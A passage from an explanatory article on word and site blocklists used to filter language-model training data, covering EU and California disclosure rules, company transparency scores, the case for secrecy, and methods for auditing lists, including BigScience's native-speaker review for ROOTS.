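An organisation that builds a product on the finished model, such as a charity that runs a sexual health advice service, can test the answers, complain to the developer or switch to another model. But it can't tell from a poor answer whether a blocklist caused it, and even a sympathetic developer can't restore the removed pages without retraining the model.

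The people who wrote the discarded pages never hear about it. Their pages stay on the web, and some of them would be pleased by the removal, since many writers don't want AI companies to use their work. Those who object have nobody to appeal to, because Shutterstock no longer treats the list as its project and the companies that trained on C4 didn't choose the list's entries. The owner of a site on the Toulouse lists can ask Fabrice Prigent to take the site off, but that doesn't change a corpus that someone has already filtered.

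Blocks on a chatbot's answers get more scrutiny than filters on its training data because users notice them, as they did when ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Users can't tell from a chatbot's answers which pages were left out of its training corpus, so outsiders depend on what the developer discloses.

### What the European Union requires

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The company must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

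The Commission mentions blocklists in one question, where it asks companies for a general description of the measures they took to keep illegal content out of the training data. It gives "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples. Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets or details of their internal practices, or describe "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model".

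This wording would not cover most of what the Shutterstock list removed from C4. Using the word "twink" is legal, and so is most pornography made by and for adults. Google said it removed offensive pages because they were unlikely to help with the tasks T5 had to do, which sounds like selecting data to increase capability. A company that removed pages for the same reason today could reasonably leave the question blank.

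Readers can't calculate a removal rate from the form either, because companies report the amount of text only after filtering. They can tick one of three size ranges or give an approximate size in another unit. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so C4 would fall in it whether or not the word list was applied.

Companies must name each large public dataset they used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that kind. A company that names C4 or FineWeb has in effect disclosed the blocklists used to make that dataset, because anyone can look them up. If the company used only part of a dataset, it must also indicate its general approach to choosing that part. But a company that downloads Common Crawl and filters it with a private list doesn't have to report the result as a separate dataset.

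The narrow question about filtering fits poorly with one of the Commission's aims. The Commission's notice says that summaries may help firms that build on a model to judge how diverse the model's data is, and so to protect people from discrimination and respect cultural diversity. A firm can't judge that diversity well without knowing what the developer removed. The Commission deliberately limited disclosure to keep "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential.

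### What Google published

Companies have had to publish a summary of training content for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until August 2027 to do so for older ones. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that they had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Several major developers had released updated models since the form for these summaries came out.

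Google was one of the companies without a published summary in January. It should have published one by then, because it had put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July, a month before the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the rule.

In the summary, Google says that its "safety filtering" process "may involve" removing irrelevant or harmful content, including pornography, violence and child sexual abuse material. The Commission had asked only about illegal content, so Google volunteered slightly more by mentioning pornography. But "may" leaves open whether Google removed any of this material, and the company doesn't say whether it used word lists, site lists or classifiers.

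Google is just as general about its sources. It was asked on the form to name large public datasets and the top 10% of websites by the amount of text they supplied. It answered both questions with categories such as educational, government, legal and research sites. Nobody can look up a dataset's filters without its name, so these answers also prevent readers from finding a blocklist indirectly.

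The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It is unclear whether the office will use them over a vague paragraph on filtering. Blankvoort and colleagues warn that it may prioritise other duties under the Act, and that the Commission has given no guidance on how to judge whether a summary is good enough. Their method for scoring summaries has 242 checks, 17 of them on the data processing section.

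### What California requires

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI intended for public use in the state to publish a "high-level" account of their training data. The account must cover filtering, with developers stating whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and why (California Legislature, 2024).

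This question is broader than the European one because it applies whether or not the removed text was illegal, so it covers obscenity lists, toxicity classifiers and quality filters. It is also much easier to answer, because a developer could write that it filtered the data to improve quality and safety. That would be true of nearly every language model, and a reader would learn nothing from it about how the filter treated the word "twink".

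Taken literally, the question also covers only changes made "by the developer". A company that downloads C4 with the word list already applied has not done that filtering itself. Open corpora inherit much of their filtering from earlier projects, so the answer could omit a good deal of it unless the company names the corpus in response to another question.

Parker notes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the legislature did not define "high-level" or provide a way to enforce the law. Enforcement may still be possible. *AB 2013*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, cites a committee hearing analysis that predicted the state would rely on its Unfair Competition Law. The guide also warns that developers may have to document data they assembled years earlier. For a blocklist, that could mean asking engineers to recall why they chose it.

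### What companies disclose when researchers ask

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities ask for more detail than either law requires, although companies don't have to answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure questions, worth one mark each. The average score fell to 41, from 58 the year before. Harder questions probably explain part of the fall, since 55 of the 100 were new and the team had made others stricter.

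Three of the questions are about how a company turns the data it collects into the data it trains on. The table compares OpenAI's and IBM's answers, as recorded in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* and the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM).

| Question | OpenAI, for its model o3 | IBM, for its Granite models |
|---|---|---|
| What methods does the company use? | "Rigorous filtering" | Eight steps, including a site blocklist and a filter for hate, abuse and profanity |
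| What is each method for? | Reducing personal information | A purpose for every step; the blocklist removes data suspected of being pirated or malicious |
| How does the company carry it out? | Its own moderation tool and safety classifiers | An in-house program checks addresses against the list; classifiers flag hateful and abusive text |
| Score | 0 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 |

At least three other companies also scored zero on these questions. Midjourney and Mistral earned no marks on data, computing or other resources for building a model. Anthropic earned at most three marks in that part of the index, all for its answers on how it acquires data.

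IBM earned full marks on the index, but a company can earn all three without publishing a single entry from its blocklist. IBM's answers don't include the sites on its list or the share of text that the list removes. An outsider can still learn from them that a list exists and what it is for, which is enough to ask a sensible question about it.

The answers also describe only IBM's own processing. The first source on IBM's list of its largest public datasets is FineWeb, whose makers had already used a blocklist to remove adult sites. A determined reader can learn this by following IBM's references to *GneissWeb* and then to the papers behind FineWeb. IBM also lets an outside auditor, Schellman, see the training data as part of a certification of how it manages AI. This is closer to a review than anything C4 received, although an auditor checking management procedures may never look at individual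 blocklist entries.

Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about their data, but don't think this explains everything, because companies facing the same conditions disclose very different amounts. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that mainly sell to other businesses earned about five times as many marks for disclosing how they build their models as the other nine. One likely reason is that business customers ask about this before they sign a contract, an opportunity that users of a free assistant don't have.

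### The case for keeping lists secret

The usual argument for secrecy is that people will evade a list they can read. This is a serious concern for guardrails, because someone who wants a chatbot to write abuse can check the list and choose a spelling that isn't on it. Secrecy only slows this down, since users can find blocked words by trial and error, and one researcher worked out the 1,170 coded entries on Copilot's list.

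The argument is weaker for pretraining filters, because few people who write web pages are trying to get them into a training corpus. A propaganda outlet that wants a model to repeat its stories would still benefit from knowing which sites and phrases a developer blocks. But the developer could withhold some entries and still publish who wrote the list and how much text it removed.

O'Brien and colleagues published only a random sample of their list of terms related to biological threats. The complete list might help someone looking for such material, but the sample was enough to show outsiders that the list contained ordinary words.

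Some companies may also not want to publish a file full of slurs. The Shutterstock list has been public since 2012, and it probably hasn't taught anyone an insult they couldn't have found elsewhere. A company that still objects can publish a coded version and a tool for looking up single words. A gay history archive could then check whether "homoerotic" is on the list without the company displaying the rest.

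Companies also argue that filters are trade secrets. Before the Commission had settled its form, Open Future (2024), a European think tank, replied that trade secrets should not be a "blanket justification" for withholding information when there are legitimate reasons to publish it. The companies' argument is stronger for some filters than for others. An obscenity list has little commercial value when anyone can download one free, as Google did. A quality classifier is worth much more to a competitor because it affects how well a model performs. But quality filters also remove far more text than word lists do, and the share of African American English fell most sharply under one of them. Companies therefore have the strongest case for keeping secret some of the filters that outsiders most need to examine.

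A company can describe a filter in general terms without revealing its details. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosing this much reduces security little or not at all. Their argument is about theft, not blocklists, but a general description of a filter should be no more dangerous than a general description of a company's defences against theft.

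### Whose list?

Publishing a list lets people who disagree with its contents criticize it. In a 2026 framework, GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, asked AI developers to protect LGBTQ expression and curb hostile content. Conservative critics call this censorship based on another group's list.

A word list treats a slur the same way whether it is used as an insult or reclaimed, so it is hard to meet both of GLAAD's requests with one. The models that Dorn and colleagues tested were also poor at distinguishing the two uses, so a classifier may not solve the problem. A developer who wants to meet both requests needs a filter or human reviewers able to make this distinction.

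The critics' case is strongest on disputed subjects. Almost everyone would call a threat hostile, but people disagree about whether it is hostile to reject a trans person's account of their own gender. A developer who removes such statements takes a side in a political argument without telling the model's users. A supporter of the framework could answer that leaving everything in is also a choice, because a model trained on a lot of abuse may repeat it to the people it targets.

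"Censorship" is a strong word for leaving a page out of a training corpus, since anyone can still read the page online. The word fits better when a filter stops a chatbot from discussing a view at all. The same distinction applies to critics' claim that the Shutterstock list silenced gay writers.

The two sides agree more about procedure. Both want to know what developers filter, and both have run into undisclosed blocklists. A blocklist stopped members of Queer in AI from typing the name of their own workshop. The conservative group MRC Free Speech America wrote about ChatGPT blocking the name of law professor Jonathan Turley. Copilot's list contained both "Israel" and "Palestine", so people on either side of that dispute could have complained about it.

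Both would also have reason to object to Tilde's topic filter for Russian text, which could have removed a gay Russian's memoir as well as a conservative's essay on marriage. They can object only because Tilde described the filter.

A drawback of publishing a list is that campaigners will press the developer to add some entries and remove others. The easiest response is to block whatever anyone complains about, so the developer would need someone with the authority to refuse requests and the duty to explain each refusal.

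## How can a list be tested, and what can replace it?

A developer can find out what a blocklist removes before training a model on the remaining text, when there is still time to change the list. Dodge and colleagues did much of this work on C4 from outside Google, two years after the company built the corpus.

### Auditing a list before using it

The first step is to move matching pages into a separate store instead of deleting them, and to record every list entry each page matched. Storage is not an obstacle, since the versions of C4 with and without the list differ by 75 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

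For each entry, a program then counts the removed pages that contain it and the removed pages that contain it but no other entry on the list. The second count shows how many pages would come back if the developer dropped the entry. On the Shutterstock list, the second count for "gay sex" would be zero, because "sex" is also on the list and matches the same pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier reported that the most common matches in web text from 2024 were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". That ranking doesn't show which of the five words remove text that the rest of the list would miss.

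Next, people look at the entries that removed the most pages and read a random sample from each. A hundred pages per entry is enough for a first decision. If 20 of them are pornographic or abusive, the share among all the pages that entry removed is probably between 13% and 29%, so it is mostly removing the wrong pages. The readers should also see some pages that the filter kept, so that they can estimate what share of the harmless writing on a subject it removed.

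The readers need to include people who speak the dialect in question or belong to the group a word refers to. IFTAS gives two sentences that show why context matters. One calls the reader a slur, and in the other the writer remembers being called one in the street. A word list matches both. Many cases are harder, particularly with reclaimed slurs, and an outsider may not notice that there is anything to decide.

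Finally, the developer compares removal rates between groups and decides whether to keep, drop or restrict each entry. A restricted entry might count only when a second listed word appears, or only in a web address. IFTAS, for example, suggests using its *Shared Vocabulary*, a list of 35 words for moderators, to screen usernames and hashtags, and warns against using it to suppress language in general or to match parts of words. The list includes "nazi" and "hitler", which are sensible entries for screening usernames but would remove many history pages from a training corpus.

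### A worked example

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 pages in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 in white-aligned English, all from before the list was applied. The list removes 420 of the first and 62 of the second, matching the rates in C4. The ratio is 42% divided by 6.2%, or 6.8. Its uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale:

standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/420 − 1/1,000 + 1/62 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.128

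95% interval = 6.8 × e^(±1.96 × 0.128) ≈ 5.3 to 8.7

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 62, the smallest number in the calculation. Sampling 4,000 white-aligned pages instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval to about 5.9 to 7.8, but sampling 4,000 AAE pages would hardly change it.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for pages with the wrong dialect label, so an auditor should first have AAE speakers confirm the AAE pages. Only about one page in 900 had the AAE label before C4's list was applied, so a detector has to find the candidates. If speakers confirmed between 23% and 45% of the candidates, as they did for C4, they would have to read between 2,200 and 4,300 to find 1,000 AAE pages. At a minute a page, that would take each reader 37 to 72 hours.

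The auditor also takes 1,000 removed pages at random, and readers judge 310 of them pornographic. The table shows what happens when the developer drops "sex", a reclaimed slur, or both from the list. All the figures are invented except the C4 rates that the first row is based on.

| Entries dropped | AAE pages removed, of 1,000 | White-aligned pages removed, of 1,000 | Ratio | Pornographic pages let through, of 310 |
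|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 62 | 6.8 | 0 |
| "Sex" | 360 | 40 | 9.0 | 50 |
| Reclaimed slur | 240 | 60 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Both | 160 | 38 | 4.2 | 53 |

Dropping "sex" from the list keeps more pages in both dialects but worsens the ratio between their removal rates. It restores more than a third of the white-aligned pages that the list had removed, but only a seventh of the AAE pages. The gap between the two rates still narrows, from 35.8 to 32 percentage points. An auditor who publishes only the ratio could discourage a developer from making a change that helps both groups, so both rates belong in the results.

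The change would also restore some pornography. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 removed pages contain "sex" and no other entry, including the 50 pornographic ones. Scaled up to C4, dropping the word would restore about 10 million pages, 1.4 million of them pornographic, or one for every six other pages. Some developers would accept this and some would not, but they would know the effect of their choice.

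Dropping the slur cuts AAE removals by 43% and lets through almost no pornography. But some of the restored pages may be racist abuse, which the table doesn't count. A full audit needs a column for each kind of text the list is meant to catch.

Dropping both entries restores 260 AAE pages, 20 more than the two separate changes combined. Those 20 pages contain both words and nothing else on the list, so neither change alone restores them. Developers have to rerun the filter after each change instead of adding the separate counts.

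### How native speakers cut the lists for BLOOM

The best-documented review of this kind took place at BigScience, a research collaboration with more than a thousand participants. BigScience built a corpus called ROOTS and used it to train BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages. Participants chose the sources for about 62% of the text, and the other 38% came from a filtered web crawl called OSCAR.

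*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built a word filter for the web portion by collecting existing word lists and asking native speakers to prune them. The speakers were to keep only words always used in a sexual context and associated with pornography, and to remove all insults, every word for race or sexual orientation, and any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use. These instructions would remove "nipple", "sex", "bastard" and "twink" from the Shutterstock list, each for a different reason.

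The filtering demo's change log records a new list of 68 words in January 2022, without specifying the language. If that was the English list, it was about a sixth as long as Shutterstock's.

The team also changed the rule for removing a page. A single match was no longer enough, because the filter looked at how much of the page the listed words made up:

flagged-word ratio = flagged words on the page / all words on the page

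Native speakers set the cut-off for the share of flagged words in each language. If the cut-off were 1%, a 1,500-word court report could contain ten flagged words and stay in the corpus, while a 50-word forum post would be removed for containing one. The rule removes C4's bias against long pages but puts short ones at more risk, which matters for communities that mostly write online in short posts.

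This filter removed about 1% of the documents in each language, compared with 7.3% for the list in C4. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because C4 applied its list to pages that its other filters had already cleaned. BigScience's filters together removed 17.2% of the English web documents, 5.2% of the Basque and 48.8% of the Bengali, so the word list accounted for a small part of the loss.

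Even after filtering with the narrow list, the web pages tended to contain a higher share of flagged words than the sources people had chosen. The filter also did nothing about racist abuse, because the reviewers had removed all the insults from the list. BigScience kept the list narrow on purpose. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that the automatic filters were meant to find text "written by humans for humans", whatever its content. Judgments about content were left to the people who chose the sources, because they could answer for their choices.

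Laurençon and colleagues give removal rates by language, which don't show whether the new lists treated dialects more equally. The reviewers may not have been able to tell either. They set the cut-offs with a tool that showed the effect of each filter on sample pages, and BigScience's *Data filtering* says the online version could handle up to 5,000 documents at a reasonable speed. At a removal rate of 1%, a reviewer would have about 50 removed pages, enough to notice that the filter was catching advice on breastfeeding. But if AAE were as rare as in C4, the whole sample would contain only five or six AAE pages.

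Later developers can also accidentally undo a review. Xpark, an open-source tool for preparing data, takes its flagged words from several sources, including BigScience's demo and the Shutterstock list. If it simply merges them, it restores the words that native speakers removed for BigScience.

### Other ways to lose less

A reviewed list is one of six alternatives to C4's rule. The table gives an example and any measured result for each.

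| Alternative | Example | Measured result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word list | FineWeb | For C4, 41.8% of harmless openings led to toxic text without the list, and 31.8% with it | More toxic output before further training |
| Several hits instead of one | DataFlow's blocklist filter | None reported | Long pages remain at risk |
| List sends pages to a second check | O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter | Removals fell from 9.4% to 5% of documents in the final training stage | The second check makes mistakes too |
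| Labels instead of deletion | OSCAR 22.01, RedPajama-v2 | None for the trained model | Someone still has to decide |
| Review by native speakers | ROOTS | About 1% of web documents removed | Needs volunteers in every language |
| Adding text | ROOTS | 62% of the corpus came from chosen sources | Consent |

The simplest option is to leave out the word list, as Dodge and colleagues recommend. A site list can still remove much of the pornography on the web, as FineWeb's does.

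Requiring several listed words before removing a text is almost as easy. OpenDCAI's *BlocklistFilter* (2025) documents a filter in DataFlow, an open-source tool for preparing training data. By default, the filter removes a text only if it contains at least two listed words. Its English list has 403 entries, the same number as Shutterstock's had in 2021. In OpenDCAI's example, the filter keeps a sentence about the anal glands of frogs and removes a string of three insults.

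The example depends on a setting, off by default, that separates words from punctuation. Without it, the program splits text only at spaces, so it would presumably treat two of the three insults as "asshole," and "shit!" and fail to match them to the list. The abusive sentence would then have only one match and would pass.

Requiring a second hit would also likely raise the ratio between the groups' removal rates, even though both groups would lose far fewer pages. If listed words fell at random, a rule that removed 42% of AAE pages and 6.2% of white-aligned pages on one hit would remove about 10% and 0.2% on two, raising the ratio from 7 to about 50. Real pages repeat their words, so the true ratio would be lower than 50, but it would probably still rise because a group that often gets one match will also get two more often. The developer has to decide whether to judge the rule by the ratio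 or by the number of pages it saves.

A second check takes more computing. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips for their whole filtering run, which is little compared with the computing needed for training. For C4, a classifier would have to process only the 28.6 million pages that matched the list. People could not check that many, because at a minute a page it would take about 240 working years.

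O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents they removed with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the amount of scientific text stayed roughly the same. A developer with an obscenity list could do the same with cleared pages on contraception or criminal trials. But a second check can only restore pages the list has flagged, so it misses abuse that contains no listed word. A classifier that scores AAE as toxic would also repeat some of the list's worst mistakes.

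Labelling keeps every page in the corpus. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* describes how the makers of OSCAR 22.01 added automatic notes to each document so that users could choose which documents to keep. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that when building Llama 3, Meta similarly detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage. Labelling preserves the most text, but it protects nobody if the next developer deletes every labelled page, as the makers of Lucie did with those in RedPajama.

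AAE was scarce in C4 even without the word list, so no change to the list can fix the shortage. Adding text addresses it directly. For ROOTS, BigScience ran events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and LatinX in AI. Participants in the project identified 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, still made up only 0.4 of the 1,600 gigabytes, because there was so little digital text to collect.

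The choice of sources matters as well as the amount of text. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on T5 also favoured Jewish people over Arabs when it had to guess who had done something good or bad. Dodge and colleagues don't claim that the word counts caused the model's bias, and they doubt that anyone could correct many biases at once by picking websites. But because the gap varied by source, a developer who wants more text about Arabs has a reason to check who wrote it.

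### Time, disagreement and consent

Review by native speakers is slow, and volunteers can cover only so many languages. BigScience's model BLOOM covers 46 human languages, but the team used filtered web text from OSCAR in only 13, the ones for which native speakers had supplied the filter settings. Le Scao and colleagues report that a language could join the project only if at least three fluent participants committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the team processed them. The 13 included Bengali, Urdu, Vietnamese and Indonesian, for which Shutterstock has no blocklist. Requiring settings from native speakers kept some languages out of the web portion, but it gave several large ones a better filter than a ready-made list would have.

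A developer with less help can start with the 20 entries that remove the most pages. At a minute a page, reading 100 pages for each entry takes each reader about 33 hours per language. If the developer publishes the results with the list, others can reuse them.

Reviewers also disagree, as the AAE speakers who checked C4's text for stereotypes did, and reading more text doesn't resolve that. BigScience's instructions avoid much of this disagreement because they call for a narrower judgment. It is easier to settle whether a word has a medical use than whether a page is offensive.

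If readers have to judge whether pages are offensive, the auditor can publish their disagreement instead of averaging their answers. Suppose three readers all call 60 of the 100 pages removed by a blocklist entry harmless, all call 25 harmful, and split on the other 15. The share of harmless removals is then between 60% and 75%, and the entry looks poor anywhere in that range. If the decision to keep an entry depends on how the disputed pages are counted, the developer has to say whether losing a harmless page is worse than keeping a harmful one.

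Lack of consent is the hardest objection to answer, and it applies most strongly to adding text. A gay teenager's posts on a support forum might help a model represent gay life more accurately, but the teenager wrote them for a few sympathetic strangers. Some advertisements in C4 already imitate AAE, and a model that has learned to write it fluently can help companies do the same. The people whose writing trained the model would gain nothing from this.

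BigScience asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*. For the web crawl, Laurençon and colleagues concede that it was next to impossible to identify individual writers and ask them. The team replaced email addresses, phone numbers and usernames there, but calls the result far from exhaustive. They also acknowledge that relying on medium and large digital sources still favours privileged speakers and varieties of a language. Getting permission from one publisher is easier than getting it from thousands of forum users, so a developer who insists on consent may end up with more newspapers and less writing from the speakers and varieties that the corpus lacked.

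Licences, privacy risks and agreements with providers also limit outside review. Because of them, BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS. It invited researchers to apply to study the full corpus, which lets outsiders check the filtering without republishing all the text.
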